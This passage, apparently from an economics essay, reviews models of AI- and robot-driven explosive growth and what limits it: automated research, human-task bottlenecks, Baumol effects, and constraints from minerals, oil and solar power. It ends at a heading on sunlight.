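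Ray and Mookherjee also prove that every industry that keeps growing becomes almost fully automated in the long run. Their proof that growth continues relies on a limit on prices. Because robots can make robots, robot services can't become too expensive compared with renting machines. Robots can also make machines, which limits the cost of building them. The return on capital therefore never falls below a certain level, and households keep saving if they find that return attractive.

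The patience condition is

β × (1 − d + 1/p) > 1

where β is the value that a household places today on one unit of consumption next year, d is depreciation, and p is the highest cost that a machine can reach, measured in years of its own rent. A machine that costs ten years' rent returns 10% a year before depreciation. With 6% depreciation the net return is 4%, so the condition holds for households that would save for a return of 4%.

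The theorem shows that growth continues, but that growth could be very slow. The results below are for a simple example in which robots can replicate if they do more than half of a person's work. The example assumes 6% depreciation and households that value next year's consumption at 97% of this year's.

| Robot's work relative to a person's | Cost of a machine (years of rent) | Net return on capital | Long-run growth |
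|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.8 | 14.7% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 7.5 | 7.2% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 10.9 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 21.0 | −1.2% | none |

A robot that does 60% of a person's work satisfies the self-replication condition, but at that level machines cost so much to build that their rent doesn't cover depreciation. The robot has to do about 63% before investors earn anything. Modest improvements beyond that point have large effects on growth. The percentages depend on the example, but they show why proving that robots could replicate wouldn't be enough to predict an economic explosion.

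### Three kinds of fast growth

If machines replicate at a fixed rate, output grows exponentially, rising by the same percentage every year. That percentage can be very high, but it doesn't increase over time. Better technology can make it increase in two ways.

Growth is double-exponential when the growth rate rises by a steady percentage. This happens in the AK + BL economy if machines get steadily better at building machines. Suppose A starts at 0.5 and rises by 2% a year. After 35 years, A has doubled to about 1 and growth has tripled from 6% to 18%, because depreciation hasn't changed. Robot technology may improve much faster. Forethought estimates that its efficiency doubles every one to four years, in which case growth would reach 18% within four years.

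Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate rises fast enough with the level of output to make output infinite at a finite date. Each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes ten years, the second five, and each later one half as long as the one before, output doubles infinitely many times within 20 years. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the model must have stopped being accurate by that date.

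The table compares the three cases when growth starts at 5% a year and output starts at 1. In the double-exponential case, the growth rate rises by 5% a year. In the hyperbolic case, the growth rate is proportional to output.

| Years | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 20 |
| 40 | 7.4 | 595 | no value after year 20 |

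For the first ten years the differences are small. Economic data would therefore give little early warning of which kind of growth had begun.

### If machines also do the research

AI could also speed up technical progress by doing research. The usual objection is that ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more effort than the last. Economists measure this by how much technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. For the US economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek use an estimate of about one-third of a percent, from work by Bloom and colleagues.

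With returns this low, automating research alone doesn't sustain growth. Suppose machines do all the research but production still needs people. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, which pays for 1% more research machines. These eventually improve technology by another third of a percent, the next round adds a ninth of a percent, and the total approaches 1.5%. Progress then stops unless the population grows. If it does grow, automating research raises the long-run rate of technical progress from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

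Adding self-replicating capital makes each round larger. When capital can do more of the work in production, an improvement in technology leads people to accumulate more capital, which then supports more research. In Trammell and Korinek's model, 1% better technology eventually raises the capital stock by 1/(1 − α)%, where α is capital's exponent in production. Growth becomes hyperbolic if

r / (1 − α) > 1

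where r is the return to research effort, in this case one-third.

| Production | Extra capital from 1% better technology | Further improvement in technology |
|---|---|---|
| People needed, and capital can't replace them | 1% | 0.33% |
| Capital exponent of one-third | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Capital exponent of two-thirds | 3% | 1% |
| Capital exponent of 0.95 | 20% | 6.7% |

The feedback strengthens over time only if the last column exceeds 1%. Erdil and Besiroglu find nearly the same threshold, a capital exponent of 0.68, using a return to research of 0.32. In the last row, machines do all the work and natural resources receive the remaining 5% of income. If machines can replace people completely and resources don't matter, capital grows by itself, and research by machines leads to hyperbolic growth however quickly ideas get harder to find.

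This is why automated research speeds up growth that replication has already started, but may not start that growth itself. It could still help indirectly, because a surge in research could produce the robots that automate production, even if the surge faded before it led to lasting growth. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

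### Could research start the explosion alone?

Returns to research vary widely between fields. Trammell and Korinek report that a 1% increase in semiconductor research effort seems to have improved the technology by about 5%, if the industry gained nothing from discoveries elsewhere. Estimates for software are also above 1%. The estimate for the whole economy is one-third of 1%, but this might understate what AI could do. Researchers' average ability probably fell as more people went into research, and adjusting for this raises the estimate to about three-fifths of 1%. An AI company could avoid this decline in ability by running more copies of its best system.

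High returns in software don't guarantee explosive economic growth, since better software alone can't do physical work such as mining and construction. Researchers may also need information that comes only from using new products in the real world. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software research alone could sustain accelerating AI progress at about 50%. It gives about 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for the production of more chips. These are judgements about AI progress rather than economic output, but the highest is for chip production, the feedback that most resembles self-replicating capital.

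In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the connections between research fields. Better software makes chip research more productive, for example, and better chips let AI developers run more software. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates an economic feedback. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation based on trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

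*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language summary by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the threshold at only 13% for an economy that automates the same share of tasks in every sector. This appears to conflict with the finding that automated research may not start explosive growth. The results differ partly because the model includes the high returns to research in software and chips. It also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, so the tasks people still do never become a severe bottleneck. That assumption seems hard to accept, because most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below one.

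Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important. When they include bottlenecks, explosive growth is still possible, but only if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough to offset them. They also note that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth. The 13% figure is best taken as a sign that research feedbacks could matter well before full automation, and the six-year figure as an illustration of how fast they might work with few obstacles.

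All these models assume that adding more researchers always speeds up progress. Trammell (2026) doubts this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, because some steps in research have to follow others. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers join the project, since they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting the next. Better simulators and better ways of coordinating AI systems would let more researchers work at once. If these tools improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer or may not happen at all.

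A fixed limit on how fast technology can improve would affect research much more than replication. Trammell and Korinek find that, even with such a limit, growth would be double-exponential once machines could do all the work of production. Machines would keep multiplying, and each generation would build the next a little faster.

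## What happens if some work still needs people

Suppose robots can mine, smelt, machine and assemble, but only people can wire a new factory. Robots could then multiply until every electrician was busy. After that, new factories would open only as fast as people could wire them.

Work that still needs people is a weak link, which economists also call a bottleneck. A well-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle. The "O-ring theory" of development is named after these seals, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Output might still rise a long way before the remaining human work limited it, and by then machines might have taken over that work too.

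### The ceiling on output

In the task model of Aghion and colleagues, production requires many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do a share b, which rises as automation proceeds. In the simplest version, a worker produces one unit of any task, and a unit of capital produces one unit of any automated task.

Suppose 100 workers are split evenly across 20 tasks. If machines take over 19 of the tasks, all 100 workers can move to the last one and do 20 times as much of it as before. If production needs the tasks in strict proportions, output can rise twentyfold, provided there is enough capital to do 20 times as much of the other 19 tasks. Capital beyond that adds nothing. More generally, if L workers would produce L units of output by doing every task themselves, and machines take over a share b of the tasks, output cannot exceed L / (1 − b).

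The ceiling is higher if firms can partly make up for scarce human work by using more of the automated tasks. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the production function is

Y = 1 / (b²/K + (1 − b)²/L)

As capital accumulates, b²/K shrinks towards zero, which leaves a ceiling of L / (1 − b)². With one human task in twenty, that is a 400-fold rise. For any elasticity σ below one, the ceiling is

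L / (1 − b)^(1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks automated | Strict proportions | Elasticity of 0.3 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 95% | 20 | 72 | 400 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |

There is no ceiling if the elasticity is one or more.

Approaching the higher ceilings takes a great deal of capital. With an elasticity of 0.5 and 95% of tasks automated, one worker and 19 units of capital produce 20 units of output, but one worker and 361 units of capital produce only 200.

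The table also starts from an economy in which people do every task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already do about 81% of tasks in American private business. If the human share fell from 19% to 5%, the ceiling under strict proportions would rise less than fourfold. A twentyfold rise from today would require the human share to fall to about 1%.

### Whether freed workers can do what is left

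These ceilings assume that anyone can do the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti also calculate what happens if unlimited machine work replaces some inputs and nothing else changes, so that the displaced workers don't move to other tasks. If the replaced inputs used to account for a share s of costs, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so an infinite supply of it would raise output by 2% with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and by 0.9% with the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. They then suppose that AI supplies unlimited cognitive labour, which they assume earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by only 19%.

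That figure is so low partly because the calculation assumes the former office workers do nothing afterwards. Suppose instead that they take physical jobs, and that they are as good at them as the existing workers and just as numerous, so the physical workforce doubles. Suppose also that people invest enough for the capital stock to grow in proportion to output. The same production function then gives much larger gains.

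| | Capital stays fixed | Capital grows with output |
|---|---|---|
| Freed workers stay idle | 19% | 35% |
| Freed workers do physical work | 48% | 169% |

As machines take over more tasks, output depends more on whether the workers they free can move to the remaining ones. If machines do 95% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, unlimited capital raises output 3.6 times when freed workers stay idle and 72 times when they all move to the remaining tasks. Most cases would fall somewhere between. An accountant might learn to look after children fairly quickly but need years to become an electrician. If tasks had to be done in fixed proportions and only one in ten freed workers could do the remaining 5%, output might rise less than threefold.

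### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly, including many services, expand. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

Suppose a factory worker and a nursery teacher earn the same wage. If the factory worker's output and wages both double, the nursery has to pay twice as much or lose its teachers, although each teacher still looks after the same number of children. Childcare then costs twice as much relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying nearly as much of it, more of their spending goes to the industry that improves least, and economy-wide growth slows towards that industry's rate. Aghion and colleagues show that this effect can keep growth steady, and capital's share of income well below 100%, even when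 machines do almost everything.

Computers seem to fit the pattern. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US private business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now has some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Computing power became so cheap that firms now buy far more of it with a smaller share of their spending. This supports an elasticity of substitution below one between computing and other work.

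It is weaker evidence about AI, because those computers needed people to tell them what to do. Jones similarly notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. If AI can make such decisions too, one of the weak links that limited computers would disappear.

### Why Jones and Tonetti expect a slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti extend the task model by letting machines and people improve at different rates. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply. Part of output funds research that improves the machines, so automation and research reinforce each other. But tasks are poor substitutes for one another (the elasticity of substitution is 0.3), so the tasks that people still do hold back the whole process.

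To estimate the pace of automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines did each of them in each decade. Across private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and their productivity in automated tasks grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, later growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that more capital and labour don't explain) would have been 87% lower.

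They then simulate two futures, one in which AI continues the historical pattern and one in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have.

| | AI continues the past | Whole economy resembles computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
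| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060 if no task always needs people |

Jones and Tonetti describe these figures as preliminary, and they have changed between versions. In the January 2026 version, the historical case put income 19% above trend by 2060. In slides he presented in May, Jones raised the highest labelled growth rate in the computer case to 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to one of his talks, dates that rate to 2040.

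Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do every task. If they can, growth explodes. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the historical case, the two paths look the same for about 75 years, so it would again be hard to tell from growth statistics which one the economy was on.

The estimates are most fragile where they rely on ChatGPT's judgements. Halving the automation rate cuts machines' estimated lead over people in private business from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Even if the estimates are right about the past, AI may not follow the same course. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that research in the model improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas firms would have strong reasons to aim it at the bottlenecks. The model also has no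 digital workers that companies can accumulate through investment. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

Bayesian Investor objects that AI systems now learn many kinds of task, while earlier machines each did one. He expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. He thinks the elasticity hardly matters once the weak links no longer need human labour. That follows if he is right about robots, but his main evidence is rapid progress on cognitive tasks, and it isn't clear that progress on physical tasks will be as rapid.

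### How quickly the last tasks would have to go

Binder accepts that machines may be unable to do some tasks at first. He argues that if people must still do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen can move to it, so output can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers. He thinks someone will probably have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks by then.

The time that leaves depends on the growth rate. A twentyfold rise takes about 150 years at 2% a year and 11 years at 30%. If output doubled every year, as Binder thinks possible once production is automated, the same rise would take just over four years. Faster growth leaves researchers fewer years to automate the last tasks, although they would have far more machines to help them.

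Automation also raises the ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.3, automating 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year raises it by about 2.4% a year, which is close to past growth. Faster growth can continue only if people's share of tasks shrinks much faster.

| Growth to sustain | Human tasks to automate each year, elasticity of 0.3 | Under strict proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
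| 30% | 17% | 23% |
| 100% | 38% | 50% |

These figures assume that the workforce stays the same size and people don't get better at the remaining tasks. An economy that starts well below its ceiling could also grow faster for a while.

Binder therefore disagrees with Jones and Tonetti less about arithmetic than about how hard the last tasks are to automate. Growth is slow in Jones and Tonetti's simulations because machines take over a long tail of tasks late. Retraining doesn't explain it, since freed workers move to the remaining tasks in those simulations too. Binder starts from AI that can already do all the cognitive work people do, including controlling a robot. If such AI existed, the past rate of automation would be a poor guide, because engineers had to design most earlier machines for particular jobs. But "one task in twenty" is Binder's illustration, and he doesn't estimate how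 long the last one would take to automate.

### Automation against accumulation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, build their model around the difficulty of the last tasks. Tasks differ in complexity, and technology gradually automates more complex ones. If there are always enough tasks of still greater complexity, people never run out of work, and wages may rise for ever. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse.

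Wages can also fall before that point. Automation pushes workers into fewer tasks, which makes their labour less scarce, while investment makes the output of automated tasks more plentiful and so raises the value of the remaining human work. The production function above shows these opposing effects when the elasticity is 0.5 and there is one worker.

| Share of tasks automated | Capital | Output | Wage |
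|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19 | 13.6 | 7.4 |
| 90% | 19 | 19.0 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 19 | 20.0 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 100 | 86.8 | 18.8 |

Automating more tasks with the same capital raises output but cuts the wage by 86%. More investment then raises the wage far above its original level. An economy with many weak links can therefore be good for workers, as long as capital accumulates faster than automation spreads to new tasks.

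*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* leaves the timing open. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes similar scenarios with full automation in 20 years or in five, but takes those dates from forecasts by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, so they are assumptions of the model.

Accumulation might also speed up automation. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), machines learn a task from data, and firms generate the data by producing things. For instance, a company that runs more driverless taxis collects more driving data, which improves its cars. Each kind of data mainly helps with one task but can also help with related ones.

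Weak links can help automation in this model. When tasks are strong complements, firms have to keep doing the ones that machines do badly, and this generates the data that machines lack. If firms could easily substitute other tasks, they might concentrate on what machines already do well and never collect enough data about the rest. Even then, the economy eventually automates fully if data from each task can help with others and every task is connected to every other in this way, directly or through intermediate tasks.

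With a fixed amount of capital, though, the last stage of automation is slow. The share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time. For example, if it fell in inverse proportion to time and was 10% after ten years, it would reach 5% in year 20 and 1% in year 100. People keep those tasks because using machines for them would cost more. Farboodi and colleagues prove that once firms can accumulate capital, growth becomes explosive in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements (with an elasticity of substitution below one) and more data brings steeply diminishing returns. The proof depends on data never losing its value, and it doesn't cover tasks that machines can't learn from any amount of data.

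Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for growth to continue unhindered, from supplementary work, which need not. In his model AI can do any valuable work, given enough computing power. As computing power expands, firms automate all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people, because replacing them isn't worth the computing it would take. Output then grows in proportion to computing power, with a separate contribution from labour, much as in the AK + BL economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

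In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), Restrepo suggests that future growth may not depend on much of the work people do now, and that machines may never take over that work. If so, millions of people could keep their jobs without slowing growth, and the number of jobs AI hasn't replaced would be a poor measure of how fast an economy can grow. But Restrepo assumes that machines can do all the bottleneck work, so his result doesn't hold if, for example, people have to install every power line.

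### Childcare and power lines

Jones and Tonetti name several tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for at least a few decades, including helping a confused patient with dementia through the night, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Only the rewiring is plainly part of making physical capital, although business deals can also delay a factory.

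Their model doesn't separate these cases. It has a single final good, which people can consume, invest or spend on research, and every task helps to produce it. In the model, a shortage of kindergarten teachers therefore slows the production of robots. That wouldn't happen in an economy like the earlier one, where machines make all the capital goods by themselves. Trammell and Korinek cite a conjecture by Korinek that people may remain in demand for childcare, sport, the arts and religious services even after machines can do everything, but this demand wouldn't stop robot factories from building more robot factories.

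Even a small amount of human work could limit growth if every new robot depends on it. Suppose each new robot, along with its share of new factories and power stations, requires 100 hours of electrical work that only people can do. A million electricians working 2,000 hours a year could then support 20 million new robots a year. Doubling robot production would require another million electricians or half as many hours per robot.

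Some work outside factories could also slow machine-making. Conversable Economist suggests that organisational and political change may be a weak link, and Korinek expects people to keep a role in overseeing AI. If officials had to inspect every mine and power station in person, the supply of inspectors could limit growth even if robots did all the building. Governments could relax that rule, but they couldn't use legislation to remove a technical limit, such as a robot's inability to fit a cable.

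Bottlenecks in services are therefore weak evidence against self-replicating capital, much weaker than bottlenecks in construction, repair and mining. Economy-wide estimates of automation, including Jones and Tonetti's, combine both kinds of bottleneck.

### Why GDP might hardly move

Machine output could grow rapidly while measured GDP grew slowly. Statisticians calculate GDP growth by weighting the growth of each product by its share of spending. If machine-made goods account for 20% of spending and their output grows by 70% a year, they add 14 percentage points to GDP growth. At a 5% share, the same growth adds only 3.5 points.

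Baumol's cost disease could bring that share down quickly. Suppose the output of human services stays constant and the elasticity of substitution between goods and services is 0.5. As goods become plentiful, their price relative to services falls by about 65% a year, faster than their quantity rises.

| Year | Output of goods | Share of spending | Points added to GDP growth at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
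| 0 | 1 | 20% | 14 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 13% | 9.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 8% | 5.6 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 5% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 202 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

After ten years there are about 200 times as many goods, but they barely affect GDP growth any more. Even an infinite supply would raise GDP by only 25% in total. The same arithmetic makes infinite software worth about 2% of GDP.

Binder measures physical output instead of GDP, partly because an industrial explosion would drastically change the prices used to calculate GDP, and partly because military power and material abundance depend on how much an economy builds. A country with 200 times as many drones and power stations as its neighbour would be far more powerful, even if their GDPs grew at similar rates. GDP would be the better measure for parents who mainly want cheaper childcare.

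The slow-GDP case also assumes that people spend most of their income on services, which might not be true in a robot boom. Binder's fastest growth rates require investors to put most output into new machines, and GDP includes those machines. If capital goods made up half of all spending, 70% growth in their output would add 35 percentage points to GDP growth, so the boom would be clearly visible in GDP while it lasted.

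## Land, minerals and energy as limits

Land, minerals and sunlight are fixed factors, meaning inputs that investment can't increase. Robots could replace every worker in a mine, for example, but they wouldn't add any ore to the ground. A fixed factor can stop growth just as the single worker did in the textbook economy.

Trammell and Korinek add such a factor to their model and call it land for short. If machines do all the work, the production function becomes

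Y = A × K^a × W^(1−a)

where A is the level of technology, W is the fixed amount of land, and a is the share of income that goes to capital and labour together. (This version leaves out human workers, because their part of that share becomes negligible as machines multiply.) Landowners receive the rest. If they receive 5%, the upper estimate for natural resources today, a is 0.95.

Capital has diminishing returns again, because more and more machines share the same land. The table shows how this economy grows with one unit of land, the usual 24% saving rate and 6% depreciation, and no technical progress.

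| Years | Capital | Growth of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 18% |
| 49 | 1,000 | 11% |
| 134 | 1 million | 6% |
| 311 | 1 billion | 2.5% |
| 1,700 | 1 trillion | 0.03% |

Growth stops at about 1.1 trillion units of capital, but it takes three centuries to slow to close to familiar rates. In the textbook economy, where capital's share was one-third, it stopped at eight units.

If technical progress continues at a steady rate g_A, the economy keeps growing indefinitely, and its growth rate settles at g_A / (1 − a). This is the textbook formula for long-run growth, except that a now includes labour's share as well as capital's.

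Suppose technology improves by 1% a year. If people do the work and only capital, which earns a third of income, can accumulate, output grows by 1.5% a year. If machines do the work and capital earns 95% of income, with the other 5% going to natural resources, output grows by 20% a year. This result depends heavily on the resource share. Growth would be 10% a year if that share were 10%, and 5% if it were 20%.

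Land also prevents steady progress from producing double-exponential growth. Trammell and Korinek consider this a technicality when a is close to one, which seems right as long as the resource share stays small.

### When machines can't make up for scarce resources

The formula above keeps that share at 5% by assumption, because it sets the elasticity of substitution between capital and resources to one. Trammell and Korinek chose this value as a compromise between a hard limit and no drag on growth.

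The harsher possibility is that machines and resources are gross complements. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same 5% share at the start, the production function is

Y = 1 / (0.95/K + 0.05/W)

With one unit of land, this gives the following.

| Capital | Output | Resource share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 98% |

Output can never exceed 20, or 3.6 with an elasticity of 0.3. Only technology that gets more out of each hectare or ton of ore can raise this limit. If such technology improves by 2% a year, the limit rises at the same rate, and eventually so does output, however fast robots could otherwise multiply.

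Resources earn 5% of income at the start of both examples, so today's low share can't show which example is closer to the real economy. A resource that factories couldn't do without can still be cheap while miners have good deposits to dig. Once those deposits run out, its price can rise faster than firms cut their use of it, and its share of income then rises too.

The trend in the share is somewhat better evidence. According to Trammell and Korinek, the share isn't rising appreciably, so discoveries, substitutes and better mining seem to have kept up with growth. Forethought similarly points out that resource shortages have never capped GDP growth, and that predictions that they would cap it have often been wrong. But industry had decades to adapt to each doubling of output. If output doubled every year or two, industry would have to find substitutes and open new mines much faster, although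 it would also have far more machines to do it with.

The supply of minerals is less fixed than the supply of land. Trammell and Korinek note that rare-earth metals, which many electronic products need, occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so people can keep extracting them as long as there is enough energy. The effect on growth depends on how much more machinery and energy it would take to mine poorer ores.

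### Copper is scarcer than iron

Binder works this out metal by metal in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He assumes that the cost of mining is inversely proportional to the ore's grade, its metal content, because halving the grade means processing twice as much rock. The table shows the capital needed to mine a ton of each metal in a larger economy, as a multiple of the capital needed now.

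| Metal | Economy twice today's size | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium (a rare earth) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Iridium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The supply of iron and aluminium ore is effectively unlimited. The poorest iron ores that miners use still contain about half as much metal as the richest, and aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. Smelting aluminium takes a lot of electricity, about 15 megawatt-hours a ton, so its production depends more on energy than on ore.

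Copper is harder to supply because miners are working poorer ores, with about 0.5% copper today compared with about 2% in 1900. Nearly all the copper ever mined, some 800 million tons, is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would mean mining about as much again. Binder estimates that the grade would then fall to 0.37%. It would fall to 0.25% in an economy five times today's size and 0.15% in one ten times today's size.

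There may be a barrier at a copper concentration of around 0.1%. Above it, copper forms separate mineral grains that a mill can sort from the rock. Below it, the atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. With today's designs, the tenfold economy might run short of copper even before reaching that barrier. If copper use rose in step with capital, it would need about 7 billion tons of new copper, but the series estimates the world's total resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 5–6 billion tons.

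Manufacturers would therefore have to use less copper. For many purposes they could switch to aluminium, which most overhead power lines already use. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Motors with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large.

Dysprosium goes into magnets that have to work at high temperatures. It occurs mixed with other rare earths in fixed proportions, so miners would have to process 50 to 100 times as much material as the dysprosium they wanted and stockpile or discard the rest. Ferrite magnets could replace these magnets but store only about a tenth as much energy. Seabed deposits could supply more nickel and cobalt than all land reserves, but no company had mined them commercially by 2025, and Binder leaves them out of his estimates.

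Higher mining costs would have surprisingly little effect on growth. By the series' estimate, an automated economy that ran its plants round the clock and reinvested everything would double in 10.6 months at today's mining costs, and in 10.8 months if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines became ten times as capital-intensive. Binder estimates that mining is about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would divert few machines from other work.

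That calculation assumes that factories can always get the metal they need by devoting enough machinery to mining, so it measures the effect of higher costs but not of running out. One reader of the series raised gold and silver as a harder case and estimated that extracting today's output of both from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. The reader accepted that people would use less gold as its price rose, but electronics depends on it.

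Binder's list of metals doesn't include gold or silver, though his growth model groups them with iron ore. Making that group 20 times as capital-intensive would raise the doubling time to 12.9 months, but this is far less than the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in capital intensity that mining common rock might bring. Binder generally expects manufacturers to respond to scarcity by using less and finding substitutes, which is plausible for jewellery and bullion but harder to judge for electronics.

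### Oil runs short first

Metals stay in use, but people burn most of the oil they extract. People have used about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building today's capital stock took roughly 500 billion of the barrels used. The rest went on transport, heating and other uses.

Quadrupling the capital stock would mean building three more stocks of the same size, which would take all 1,500 billion barrels and leave nothing for lorries or aircraft. Binder estimates that doubling the stock would take 700–1,000 billion barrels with those uses included, so oil would run short between the first doubling and the second. These figures are rough, because the sectors that a self-replicating economy expands fastest, such as machinery and construction, may not use oil in the same proportions as industry in general.

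Natural gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times larger, and coal for much longer, though burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate. Another reader objected that chemical plants can already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel. Binder replied that his limit on oil applies only to today's production methods and that oil has plenty of substitutes, such as hydrogen.

Depletion of oil and gas slows growth more than depletion of metals because extracting oil and gas uses far more capital. The doubling time would rise from 10.6 months to 14 if oil and gas extraction became five times as capital-intensive, and to 20 months if it became ten times as capital-intensive.

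### What electrification costs

An economy could avoid both depletion and emissions by running on electricity from sources other than fossil fuels. In Binder's model, one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, since electric motors waste much less energy than engines. But solar panels and nuclear plants require more capital than a fossil-fuelled grid, and the economy has to build that capital before it can use the power to build anything else. The next table shows the doubling time in months if a single technology supplied the whole grid, using actual costs for 2023 and projected costs for later years.

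| Source of power | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Wind | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Nuclear | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 22 | 18 | 17 |

The first two rows are less attractive than they look, because factories that stop at night or in calm weather produce less with the same machines. With batteries at 2023 costs, the economy takes about twice as long to double as it would with fossil fuels.

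A reader pointed out that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed, adding that batteries can be expensive. If the cost of storage rose in proportion to the hours stored, twelve hours at 2030 costs would lengthen the doubling time to between two and a half and three years. This crude extrapolation suggests that storage could affect the growth rate more than every metal in the earlier table.

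In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates each industry's payback time, which is how long its capital must run to produce the amount of its own product needed to replace that capital, counting everything its suppliers use. The payback time is about a month for machine-tool makers, less than three weeks for steelmakers and 1.6 years for solar power. No economy can grow faster than one divided by its longest payback time, so solar power would limit growth to 64% a year (continuously compounded) even if everything else were free.

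Most of a solar panel's mass helps it survive 25 years outdoors. An economy that doubled every few months could use panels that lasted only a year, because it would soon have many more of them. Binder, with help from the AI model Claude, sketches a plastic solar film that machines would roll out over the ground and staple down. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metal and release it by letting the metal rust, would provide power at night.

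This system, including 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would generate as much energy as it took to build in about 10 days. When factories and delays are counted, it could double in roughly 16 days. This limit applies only to the power supply, and chips or robots might take much longer to double.

The design also relies on parts that no one has proved at scale. Manufacturers don't yet mass-produce its layered perovskite solar cells, and its batteries need a catalyst to last a year when it has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. The design is good evidence that physics allows much cheaper solar power, but weaker evidence about how soon anyone could build such a system.

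Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the cells need, would run out at around 100 terawatts, five or six times the world's current energy use of 18 terawatts. Seawater could supply more iodine, and Binder thinks cells without caesium should be possible. Tin would become scarce at around 1,000 terawatts.

### How many doublings sunlight allows

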